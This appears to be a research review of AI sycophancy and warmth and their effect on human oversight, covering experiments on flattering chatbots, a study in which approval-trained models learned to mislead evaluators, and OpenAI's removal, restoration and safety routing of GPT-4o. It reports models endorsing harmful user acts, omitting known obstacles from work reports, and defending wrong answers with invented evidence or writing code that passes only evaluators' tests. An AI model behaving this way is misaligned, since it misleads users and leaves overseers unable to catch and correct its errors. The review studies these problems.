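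The newest card is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the card's main safety points, none of which is about flattery. The closest is that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Whatever the cause, a report without the bad news is more pleasant to read, and an overseer who relies on it won't know what needs correcting.

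Anthropic's classifier found the 9% in conversations that had already taken place, but a developer could run such a classifier on a new model's answers as a release check. OpenAI already has a similar method for other faults. The system card for *GPT-5.5* estimates how often the model would produce disallowed content, using a sample that resembles real traffic with users' identities removed. A sycophancy rate calculated this way wouldn't depend on whether users enjoyed the answers.

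The commercial pressure to please users remains. When GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritise this in upcoming releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes him and complains that GPT-6.2 Astra struggles to work out what users want. OpenAI could fix that fault without making the model flatter users. But if it judges its progress mainly by users' ratings, it will struggle to tell a more helpful model from a more flattering one, as it did in April 2025.

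## Do flattery and warmth make people worse at checking AI?

There is fairly good evidence that people rate agreeable answers above blunt ones and trust a system more when it gives them. They may also come back to it. In April 2025, OpenAI took users' approval of an update as a sign of its quality. But someone can enjoy a chatbot's praise and still check its arithmetic, and oversight weakens only if people catch fewer mistakes or step in less often. The evidence on whether agreeable answers make people miss errors is thin and partly contradictory.

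### Flattery usually earns higher ratings and more trust

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how readily chatbots take the user's side. They gave three sets of prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and had another language model judge whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or meant to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The third set contained 6,560 prompts describing harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto some work. The models endorsed these acts in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

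The study's best-known figure is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. The 49% is probably a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio, because it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, people imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in one of four disputes, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed people's answers, in points on a seven-point scale.

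| | Imagined dispute, reply warm or neutral (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | Real dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
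| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. But the experiments had no neutral reply, so part of each difference may come from dislike of criticism rather than enjoyment of flattery. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

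These results come close to showing a failure of oversight. In the imagined disputes, people's views moved towards a sycophantic reply that was wrong by the Reddit forum's standard. However, they had nothing to check the reply against, and nobody had asked them to look for a mistake.

In the experiment with the labels, people rated a reply lower and trusted it less when they believed an AI had written it, but it swayed their view of the dispute about as much either way. Their general wariness of AI did not protect them from a flattering answer, which suggests that people's trust in a reply is a poor guide to how much it influences them.

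Cheng and colleagues released their preprint in October 2025, so the models they tested are now old and the endorsement rates may no longer hold. The experimental results should hold for longer, because they depend more on how people react to flattery than on which model produces it.

Flattery can also reduce trust in a system. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either moved towards the person's opinion or kept to a balanced view, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Agreement raised trust when the tone was neutral but lowered it when the tone was complimentary, apparently because the combination seemed insincere. Cheng and colleagues found weak evidence of a similar effect. People trusted the adviser's integrity less when sycophantic replies were warm than when they were neutral, though this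 result was only just significant.

Obvious flattery may make people wary, as it did with some users of the April update. Calm agreement may be more dangerous because it feels like an independent opinion. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' research often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

### Warm models make more errors

Warmth is different from sycophancy. A good doctor can be kind to a patient while telling her she is wrong. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether language models can do the same.

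In a 2025 preprint, researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies more warmly. They told it to show empathy, offer reassurance and sound like a trusted friend, but to keep every factual detail the same. They then trained GPT-4o itself and four open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on the rewritten replies.

The researchers tested each model before and after this training on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise in the study's main analysis is 7.4 points, lower than the 10 to 30 points given in its abstract. In an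 example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, most models confirm that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer one may call it "an interesting response".

The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
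| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

To check whether any training would have increased errors, the researchers rewrote the same conversations in a cold style, direct and unemotional, and trained three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was significant in 79% of conditions. The warm models gave shorter replies, but controlling for length only reduced their average rise in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0. Something about warmth, or about the way people write when they are being warm, therefore seems to have caused the errors.

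Warm training barely affected standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except in the smallest model. A developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem, much as OpenAI's offline evaluations missed sycophancy in April 2025. Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm causes this problem, and a developer who rewarded accuracy at the same time might avoid it.

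The study tested models, not people, so it can't show that anyone checks a warm model less carefully. It still matters for oversight, because more errors can get through even if people check just as carefully. Warm training increased errors by about 60% on average, relative to each task's starting rate. If people missed the same share as before, about 60% more errors would get through.

### Training on approval can make errors harder to catch

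People can also miss more errors because the errors have become more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with two small models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for winning people's approval, usually as predicted by a separate model. One of the tested models answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and were paid more when they were right.

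After the models were trained, evaluators approved of their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more accurate. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer as correct.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted ratings of answers and arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
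| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues used the programming reward as a proxy for approval because their evaluators mostly judged programs by running a few simple tests.

The evaluators kept up their effort after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on the passages, as before, and spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540). Without needing to be friendly, the models had learned to defend wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, and to write tangled programs that failed in general but passed the evaluators' own tests.

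Both models were tiny by today's standards. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but their remaining mistakes may be harder for a person to spot in ten minutes.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested agreement more directly, with a later model, GPT-4.1. Twenty-four undergraduates tried to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors, using a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other. Before using each chatbot, they wrote down what they thought was wrong. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed their mistaken ideas, while the other tended to correct them.

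Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average with the less sycophantic chatbot, compared with 5% with the sycophantic one (p = .003). When asked afterwards to compare the two, 17 of the 24 students (71%) mentioned no difference related to sycophancy. Some who had noticed a difference blamed their own questions. One student who got stuck with the sycophantic chatbot said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

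Bo and colleagues also report that students spent about 47% of their working time over-relying on the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% for the other chatbot. Much of this gap follows from their definition of over-reliance, which required the chatbot to confirm a student's mistake, something a chatbot that corrects mistakes would rarely do. Students acted on the two chatbots' advice about equally often, so sycophancy did not make them less critical, but the sycophantic chatbot gave them worse advice and didn't raise the objections that might have made them reconsider.

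Liking does not explain the result either, since students rated the two chatbots as about equally enjoyable, helpful and reliable. Cheng and colleagues' participants, by contrast, preferred the sycophantic chatbot. The subject matter may explain the difference, because approval of how you treated a friend is more flattering than approval of your theory about a program. With only 24 students, the study could also have missed a modest preference.

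The study's design probably exaggerated the problem, because the researchers encouraged students to start from their own theories. A sycophantic model has less to agree with when an overseer asks an open question, and in pilot sessions the two chatbots behaved much the same when people just asked what was wrong with the code.

People struggle to correct an AI's errors even when it hasn't been made more agreeable. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the model answered correctly. On questions the model got wrong, the gain was 5 points and not significant. The study interprets this as over-reliance. But people did no worse with the AI's help than without it on those questions, so the result is weak evidence that the AI misled them.

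### Does a pleasant manner lower people's guard?

To test whether liking a system makes people skim its work, as it does for the doctor in the earlier example, researchers would need to give people the same wrong answers in either a pleasant or an unpleasant manner and compare how many errors they catch.

Few experiments test whether flattery or warmth makes people worse at checking AI. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed how people deal with plausible but false statements from AI systems. They list 18 studies and note whether each examined scepticism, checking or reliance (whether the answer affected what people decided). All 18 examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined scepticism. Only one varied how polite the system was.

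*Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, 2024) found that politeness made people less likely to believe a chatbot's false answers, the opposite of what the doctor example would suggest. In the study, 196 students took a difficult quiz of 30 multiple-choice questions. Some had no help, and the rest had a simulated chatbot that was either polite or neutral. The chatbot answered nine questions falsely, and each false answer matched one of the choices, so the researchers could see who had believed it.

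Students who used the polite chatbot were modestly better at telling its true answers from its false ones, and more cautious about accepting its answers overall. Pak and colleagues had expected something like this because they suspected that a neutral tone can seem slightly condescending, which makes people less sure of themselves and more likely to rely on the machine.

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that any pleasant manner makes people careless, but its version of politeness was rather odd. The researchers had a chatbot add phrases such as "with respect" to answers written like encyclopedia entries. One false answer, about the architect of Hearst Castle in California, ended with the statement that his role "warrants polite further inquiry". Wording like that could make people doubt an answer whether or not they liked the chatbot. Students also had to rate the chatbot's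 expertise, the quality of its answer and their trust in it before answering each question, which may have made them more careful than usual. They answered only 30 questions, which is too few for anyone to become fond of the chatbot.

Pak and colleagues summarise earlier research on machines' manners, which has mixed results. In a 2004 flight simulator study, people did as well with polite but unreliable automation as with rude but reliable automation. Later attempts to reproduce the benefits of politeness had varying success. A 2023 study found that people performed better with less polite systems when the systems did more of the thinking for them. Perhaps rudeness made people rely on the systems more, which helps when the systems are right but does harm when they are wrong.

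Cheng and colleagues' first experiment varied warmth separately from sycophancy. Whether a reply was warm and humanlike or neutral and machine-like had no significant effect on how far people believed they were in the right or on their willingness to make amends, but what the reply endorsed had a large effect. This suggests that making a chatbot's tone colder would do little to protect people's judgment if it still agreed just as readily.

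Some people treat an agreeable tone as a warning sign. Three of the students in Bo and colleagues' study associated it with poor answers from the chatbots they used in everyday life, and one said, "the agreement makes me take things with a grain of salt". But people don't always do what they say they do, and most of the students had just used a sycophantic chatbot without recognising it as one.

These studies support a narrower worry than the doctor example does. A system trained to please can make more errors, make them more convincing and stop pointing out the user's mistakes. There is little evidence yet that people check a system less carefully because they like it. But the experiments lasted minutes rather than months, and none measured whether people would report a fault to someone who could correct it.

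### How likability could help oversight

A pleasant system might even receive more scrutiny. People use it more, so they have more chances to notice its faults. If they feel at ease with it, they may question its answers instead of accepting them. People who dislike a system may stop using it without explaining why, so its developer learns little from them.

Bo and colleagues' study of students offers some evidence that warmth can help people check AI. Two students said that a positive, friendly tone encouraged them to ask questions, and one described it as "building rapport". Follow-up questions can expose a mistake that isn't apparent from a single answer. Users can also dismiss what a frank system tells them. In another chatbot session in the same study, a student rejected a correct warning and rated the chatbot as unreliable because of it. A warmer correction might have been easier to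 accept, though nobody tested that.

People who use chatbots more do not necessarily scrutinise them more, however. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* describes a study in which 254 people held 551 conversations with chatbots, and many tested them with trick questions. Participants' trust rose whether or not they found a problem. They tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts, and lacked good ways of finding subtler ones. The researchers did not vary how friendly the chatbots were, so the study doesn't show whether friendliness made people worse at checking them.

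Likability could help and harm oversight at the same time. Suppose two assistants each make an error in 10% of their answers, and people use the friendly one twice as much but notice a smaller share of its errors.

| | Curt assistant | Friendly assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per week | 100 | 200 |
| Errors | 10 | 20 |
| Share of errors noticed | 50% | 30% |
| Errors noticed | 5 | 6 |
| Errors missed | 5 | 14 |

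If users report every error they notice, the developer of the friendly assistant receives more reports, but the assistant's users also miss almost three times as many errors. Which matters more depends on the kind of error. If the errors share a cause, such as an outdated table of drug doses, a few reports may be enough for the developer to correct them all, so the extra use helps. If each error is a separate slip in one patient's summary, reporting one doesn't fix the others, and only the doctor reading each summary can catch the error in it.

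## August 2025: OpenAI removes GPT-4o and restores it within days

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it ChatGPT's default model, and began retiring eight older models from the app, including GPT-4o, the previous default for most users. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. Users lost the old models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5, and conversations begun with those models reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent.

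Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface that connects other software to its models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge's Alex Heath that subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan had also kept the old models (Heath, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*).

Users protested within hours, mostly on Reddit and on X, where they used the hashtag #keep4o. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, 10,000 people upvoted a Reddit post saying that GPT-4o had helped its writer with anxiety and depression and "wasn't just a tool for me". Around noon Pacific time on Friday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20 Plus plan and would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August, every paying user had it in the menu by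 default, but free users did not get it back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

### OpenAI's reasons

Turley told Heath that OpenAI removed GPT-4o to make ChatGPT simpler, and that cost was not a factor. He said most people find it hard to choose the right model for each question and would rather the product chose for them.

Explaining the reversal, Altman wrote in a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) that some people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. But the mistake he admitted to in that post was suddenly removing models that people depended on in their workflows. OpenAI (2026) later cited both practical needs and the model's likability. Some subscribers had said they needed more time to move uses such as creative brainstorming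 to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

Altman gave in to users' pressure to restore GPT-4o, though he did not share their feelings about it. Asked at a dinner for reporters whether he had felt any grief over the model, he replied, "I had not an ounce of that," according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. He also said that only "a very small percentage" of people had parasocial relationships with a model, meaning one-sided bonds like a fan's with a celebrity. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so even 0.1% would be 700,000 people.

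It is less clear how much money mattered. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some protesters said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Turley said that usage and growth looked good, that serving old models costs money, and that OpenAI had restored GPT-4o because a good product has to satisfy its most demanding users as well as its average ones. But he said this roughly four days after the launch, too early for most cancellations to affect revenue, and OpenAI may have wanted to keep paying customers from leaving.

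OpenAI released April's sycophantic update because its metrics were good, despite its testers' unease. When it restored GPT-4o in August, it listened to unhappy users even though its metrics looked good. This was probably a better method, since Turley is right that averages can hide what a minority feels, but both decisions favoured the more likable model.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4.5 suggests that cost limited how far it would go to satisfy users. It removed GPT-4.5 on the same day as GPT-4o, and some people missed it just as badly. One Reddit user, quoted by Daring Fireball, called it "my only friend". When the older models returned, Altman limited GPT-4.5 to Pro subscribers because "it costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run the models. The comparison with GPT-4o is imperfect because fewer people had probably asked for GPT-4.5. But it fits the pattern at Replika and Soulmate, where attachment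 had the most effect when the provider could cheaply give users what they wanted.

### What the protesters wrote

Lai collected the 1,482 public English-language posts that 381 accounts made on X using #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and labelled those that fitted any of ten categories. About 13% of the posts expressed dependence on GPT-4o as a working tool, 27% expressed relational attachment (a felt bond with it as a companion) and 6% expressed both.

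These figures probably understate how emotional the posts were. Only 55 posts (4%) fitted the category for productivity and automation. Most of the 13% seems to come from "personal relevance", a category that covers feeling respected, validated and understood. In 489 posts (33%), users treated GPT-4o as more than a tool and expected emotional understanding from it. That is more than the 27% counted as relational attachment, so the 27% must leave out some of these posts.

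Some posts described both kinds of loss. One user had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Another wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter", and complained that GPT-5 ignored users' emotions. This second user did not consider a more capable model an adequate replacement, which fits De Freitas and colleagues' experiment on updates that improved a companion.

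These are shares of posts, not people. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and one account wrote 79 posts. Anyone who used the hashtag was likely to want GPT-4o back, so the posts can't show how common that wish was among ChatGPT's users. Lai adds that people write for an audience on social media and may exaggerate their grief.

### Did losing the choice turn grief into a campaign?

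Lai argues that dependence and attachment explain why people were upset but not why they organised. Lai explains the organising as reactance, the urge to resist when someone takes a choice away. One protester wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", and called this a basic right.

To test the idea, Lai used software to search the posts for three lists of terms. The first list identified complaints about lost choice, with terms such as "no option" and "forced". The second identified rights-based protest ("rights", "democracy", "consent"), and the third identified relational protest ("grief", "friend", "soul"). The risk ratio below is the share of protest among posts that mentioned lost choice, divided by the share among the rest. A ratio of 1 would mean the two shares were equal.

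| Type of protest | Posts mentioning lost choice | Other posts | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-based | 27.7% | 14.9% | 1.85 (1.28 to 2.68) |
| Relational | 19.3% | 13.4% | 1.44 (0.91 to 2.28) |

Posts about lost choice were nearly twice as likely to talk about rights. They were also somewhat more likely to express grief or betrayal, but the interval for this ratio includes 1, so the difference may be due to chance. Lai concludes that losing the choice led people to express their grievances as claims about rights rather than intensifying their grief. But the two intervals overlap so much that the data don't establish that either link is stronger.

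The first link also depends on very few posts. The published percentages imply that the software found 83 posts about lost choice. Of the 41 that stated the loss plainly, 15% used rights-based language, the same share as among posts that didn't mention lost choice. Of the 31 that used words of coercion, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% did. Lai calls this rise suggestive rather than definitive. With 31 posts, the true share could plausibly be from about 35% to 68%, and the uncertainty is greater if a few accounts wrote several of them.

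The word lists may also create some of the association. "Removed without consent" counts as coercive language, and "consent" counts as rights-based language, so one phrase can put a post in both groups.

The human readers provide better evidence that people minded losing the choice. Lai reports that the software caught only about a tenth of the posts in which the readers saw this complaint, which implies that they saw it in roughly 45% of all posts. In about half of those, the user explicitly said that OpenAI had taken the choice away. Loss of choice was therefore a more common theme than attachment. This doesn't show that reactance caused the campaign, because users who were attached to GPT-4o would also complain that OpenAI removed it without asking them.

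Reactance alone also can't explain why the campaign formed around GPT-4o, since OpenAI removed eight models in the same way on the same day. Users' attachment to GPT-4o's personality might explain it, but so might the fact that GPT-4o had been the default and far more people had used it than any of the others.

Lai suggests another reason why people protested instead of leaving. Soulmate's users could try to recreate a companion on another app, but GPT-4o's users often felt that theirs could exist only on that model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. The same model was still available through the API, though, and Willison expected a determined few to move to other chat services that used it. Most people may not have wanted to leave their conversation history behind, or may not have known that they could move. If they didn't know, telling them about the API might have reduced the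 pressure on OpenAI even if it hadn't reversed its decision.

### Japanese and English reactions

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, nearly all of them on X, sorting each into one of six categories by its main theme. Attachment was the main theme of 58 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 English ones (38%). Only one Japanese post and five English ones mainly compared the models' performance.

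Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that Japanese people tend to define themselves more by their relationships. Alternatively, people who post on X in Japanese may differ from those who post in English, or may joke differently. Nearly a third of the English posts were jokes, memes or otherwise hard to classify. Excluding such posts from both groups raises the shares to 91% and 56%, so humour doesn't explain the whole gap. Naito classified the posts with GPT-5 as a second coder and settled the 27 disagreements alone, which leaves some room for bias because he knew what he was looking for.

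Naito draws the much larger conclusion that attachment shortens the time in which companies and regulators can control how a system behaves. He argues that once enough users are attached, they will experience even a safety update as the loss of a companion, making the update politically or commercially damaging.

Naito did not measure whether users would accept a safety update, or whether attached users were less willing than others to accept one. The posts were reactions to a product change that nobody had justified on safety grounds. He also compares four cases and finds that changes to Replika and GPT-4o produced grief, while safety filters on an image generator and the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 produced complaints about performance or cost. But he rated the level of attachment in each case himself, and differences in the tone of complaints don't show whether attachment made a change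 more likely to be reversed.

Attached users probably make it harder for a provider to correct a system, as the Replika dispute suggests. The stronger claim, that regulators lose control, fits the evidence less well, since regulators prevailed over attached users in both Italy and China.

The idea that attachment makes regulation harder to accept is plausible but has not been properly tested. To test it, researchers would need to tell attached and unattached users about the same fault, offer them the same fix, and compare what share of each group opposed it.

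### Were the newer models less empathetic?

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors lacked its empathy. If so, they were objecting to a worse product as well as to the loss of a familiar one. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the claim with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks, loneliness and self-harm. In each, a simulated user sent the same ten messages to GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The study ran each conversation five times with each model, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six scales. The table shows the three most relevant scales.

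| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | .115 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | .001 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | < .001 |

The judge found no sign that empathy had declined. The newer models were better at recognising when a user was in danger but more likely to give advice that should have come from a professional. The largest gaps appeared partway through a conversation. When the simulated user was a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. With a simulated user who had panic attacks, GPT-4o averaged 9.7 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 7.6 for GPT-5-mini.

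Keeman and Keeman's test doesn't justify their conclusion that users misread a change in caution as a loss of empathy, because neither model they tested was quite the one users were comparing. They used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and OpenAI had since changed the one in ChatGPT. They also tested GPT-5-mini rather than GPT-5. According to Axios' *ChatGPT unlocks its next level with OpenAI's major GPT-5 update* (2025), free users moved to the mini model only after using up their GPT-5 allowance.

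More importantly, they instructed all three models to be "warm, helpful, and honest". If GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o when nobody had told it to be warm, that instruction could have removed the difference users noticed. Altman accepted that there was a difference and, in a post quoted in Futurism's *To the Curb*, promised an update that would make GPT-5 warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o".

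The first author's company built the judge, nobody has compared its scores with human clinicians' scores, and most of its empathy scores were close to 9, which left little room for differences. Keeman and Keeman disclose these weaknesses and say they had expected GPT-4o to score higher.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that users loved GPT-4o because it was erratic. People remember the most intense moments of an experience, so an occasional brilliant reply may have mattered more to users than steady competence. But GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini, which was not a favourite, varied more than either. Keeman and Keeman answer that o4-mini was mainly for developers, but it was also available in ChatGPT until OpenAI removed it in August.

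The results on recognising a crisis matter more for oversight than the results on empathy. People in distress can feel how warm a reply is, but they are badly placed to notice that the model has missed a warning sign. Users could therefore sincerely campaign for a model that misses more of these signs. They could also be right to prefer it for other reasons, since it scored higher for safe advice. Thumbs-up ratings would not reveal either difference.

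### What caused the reversal

Attachment was only one of several pressures on OpenAI to restore GPT-4o. People had also lost workflows they had built around particular models. One subscriber quoted by Daring Fireball had used GPT-4o for creative ideas, o3 for logic and GPT-4.5 for writing, and cancelled when OpenAI removed them all overnight. Daring Fireball's writer had little sympathy for people who mourned GPT-4o, but he thought paying customers could reasonably expect some notice.

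GPT-5 also performed badly at first. An automatic switch chose between a faster model and one that reasoned for longer. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 August, Altman said the switch had been broken for much of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some of the people who asked for GPT-4o on the first day may have wanted a working chatbot rather than GPT-4o in particular.

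OpenAI's response makes these causes impossible to separate. In the same post, Altman said the switch would work better, Plus subscribers would get twice as much use of GPT-5, and they could keep GPT-4o. If OpenAI had repaired the switch first and waited a week, the remaining complaints would have shown how much of the protest was about GPT-4o itself. Turley told Heath that the company still wanted to find out whether people were attached to GPT-4o "for 4o's sake" or to certain qualities, such as its warmth, that OpenAI could give GPT-5.

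Attachment probably made the protest louder and more focused on GPT-4o. In both Lai's and Naito's samples, emotional posts far outnumbered posts about productivity or performance. But OpenAI might well have restored the older models even if users had not been attached to them, since customers had good reason to complain about how little notice they got and the company was still running GPT-4o for developers and Pro subscribers. OpenAI announced its reversal in about a day, far sooner than Luka had, and had little to do except restore a menu option.

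### A product decision, not a safety shutdown

OpenAI removed GPT-4o to make ChatGPT simpler, so restoring it only made the product somewhat more complicated and used some computing power. The company never told users that the model was dangerous, and it is unlikely to have thought so, since it left the model available to Pro subscribers and developers. The reversal is therefore only indirect evidence of what would happen in a safety shutdown, when users might protest less and the company would have more reason to keep the model offline.

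Replacing GPT-4o did reduce a known safety fault, whatever the reason for doing it. Days before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI had written that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", in a post quoted by Willison. Turley described GPT-5 as much less sycophantic. Restoring GPT-4o exposed paying users who asked for the old model to that fault again. Those users presumably included many of the people most dependent on it.

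Turley thought a setting could satisfy everyone by keeping the product simple for 90% of users and showing a "vocal minority" the full list of models. That compromise is sensible when people only differ in what they like. When a model has a safety fault, it has the same weakness as Luka's exemption for existing users, because the people who keep the faulty version are the ones it is most likely to harm.

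Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" may affect later decisions more than the restoration does. Notice gives users time to move their work and say goodbye, and the lack of it was one of the protesters' best arguments. But notice also gives users time to organise against a removal. Altman made no exception for unsafe models, so if a model turned out to be unsafe, OpenAI might have to either break its promise or keep the model running until the notice period ended.

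## Safety routing, final retirement and later models, September 2025 to December 2026

When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, it already knew that the model could miss signs of delusion and emotional dependency. Within weeks, it began routing some of GPT-4o's conversations to other models to work around this fault. Of the changes users have campaigned against, this one comes closest to a safety correction, because OpenAI had given a safety reason for it in advance.

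### Sending sensitive messages to another model

ChatGPT's router, which automatically switches between models, had malfunctioned at GPT-5's launch. On 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would also use the router for safety. When the system detected signs of acute distress, it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and better resisted attempts to get around them.

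Nick Turley confirmed on 27 September that testing had begun. He said in a statement reproduced by Willison that the system switched models for single messages and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress. One user's technical review, reported by The Decoder, found that even harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model, as did questions about the model's persona or awareness. People who treated GPT-4o as a companion were probably more likely than others to ask such questions.

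Subscribers were furious. According to Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, they could not turn the routing off, and it was hard to tell when a switch had happened. One user called the menu of models "basically UI theater".

OpenAI could easily have met some of these complaints. For example, it could have labelled every switched reply without making anyone less safe. The false alarms were a real problem too, since someone who mentions a funeral may not need protecting from the model she chose. The demand that adults should always get the model they pick is harder to accept. OpenAI was trying to protect people when their judgment might be impaired, and someone who is becoming delusional may well prefer the model that agrees with her.

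### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a first adjustment to the routing on 3 October. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant, its fast chat model, to handle distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. From then on, when a user selected a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o, the router sent the sensitive parts of the conversation to GPT-5 Instant. Users got faster replies, but OpenAI could still override their choice of model.

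On 28 October, OpenAI's leaders took viewers' questions in a livestream, starting with those that had the most votes. So many were about GPT-4o that Sam Altman skipped some. According to a transcript, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), he admitted that OpenAI had handled and explained the routing badly but defended its purpose. He said that some users loved GPT-4o but that it was also "causing some users harm that they really didn't want", and that people in a fragile psychiatric state could get worse while using it. He promised adults more freedom once OpenAI could verify ages. Asked whether users could sign a waiver to avoid the routing, he replied that OpenAI would not do the equivalent of selling heroin, even to people who had signed one.

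In December, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to its cheapest plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, cites a source who said slow reasoning models had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. Reasoning models also cost more to run. The rollback ended distress routing for these users too.

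The rollback may have weakened safety only slightly, even though it looks like a company dropping a safeguard for commercial reasons. Distress messages had been going to GPT-5 Instant since October, and the affected users now had its successor, GPT-5.2 Instant, by default. OpenAI said the successor scored better on its safety tests. If so, there was little reason to send these messages to another model. Attachment to GPT-4o can't explain the rollback, because free users could not select that model.

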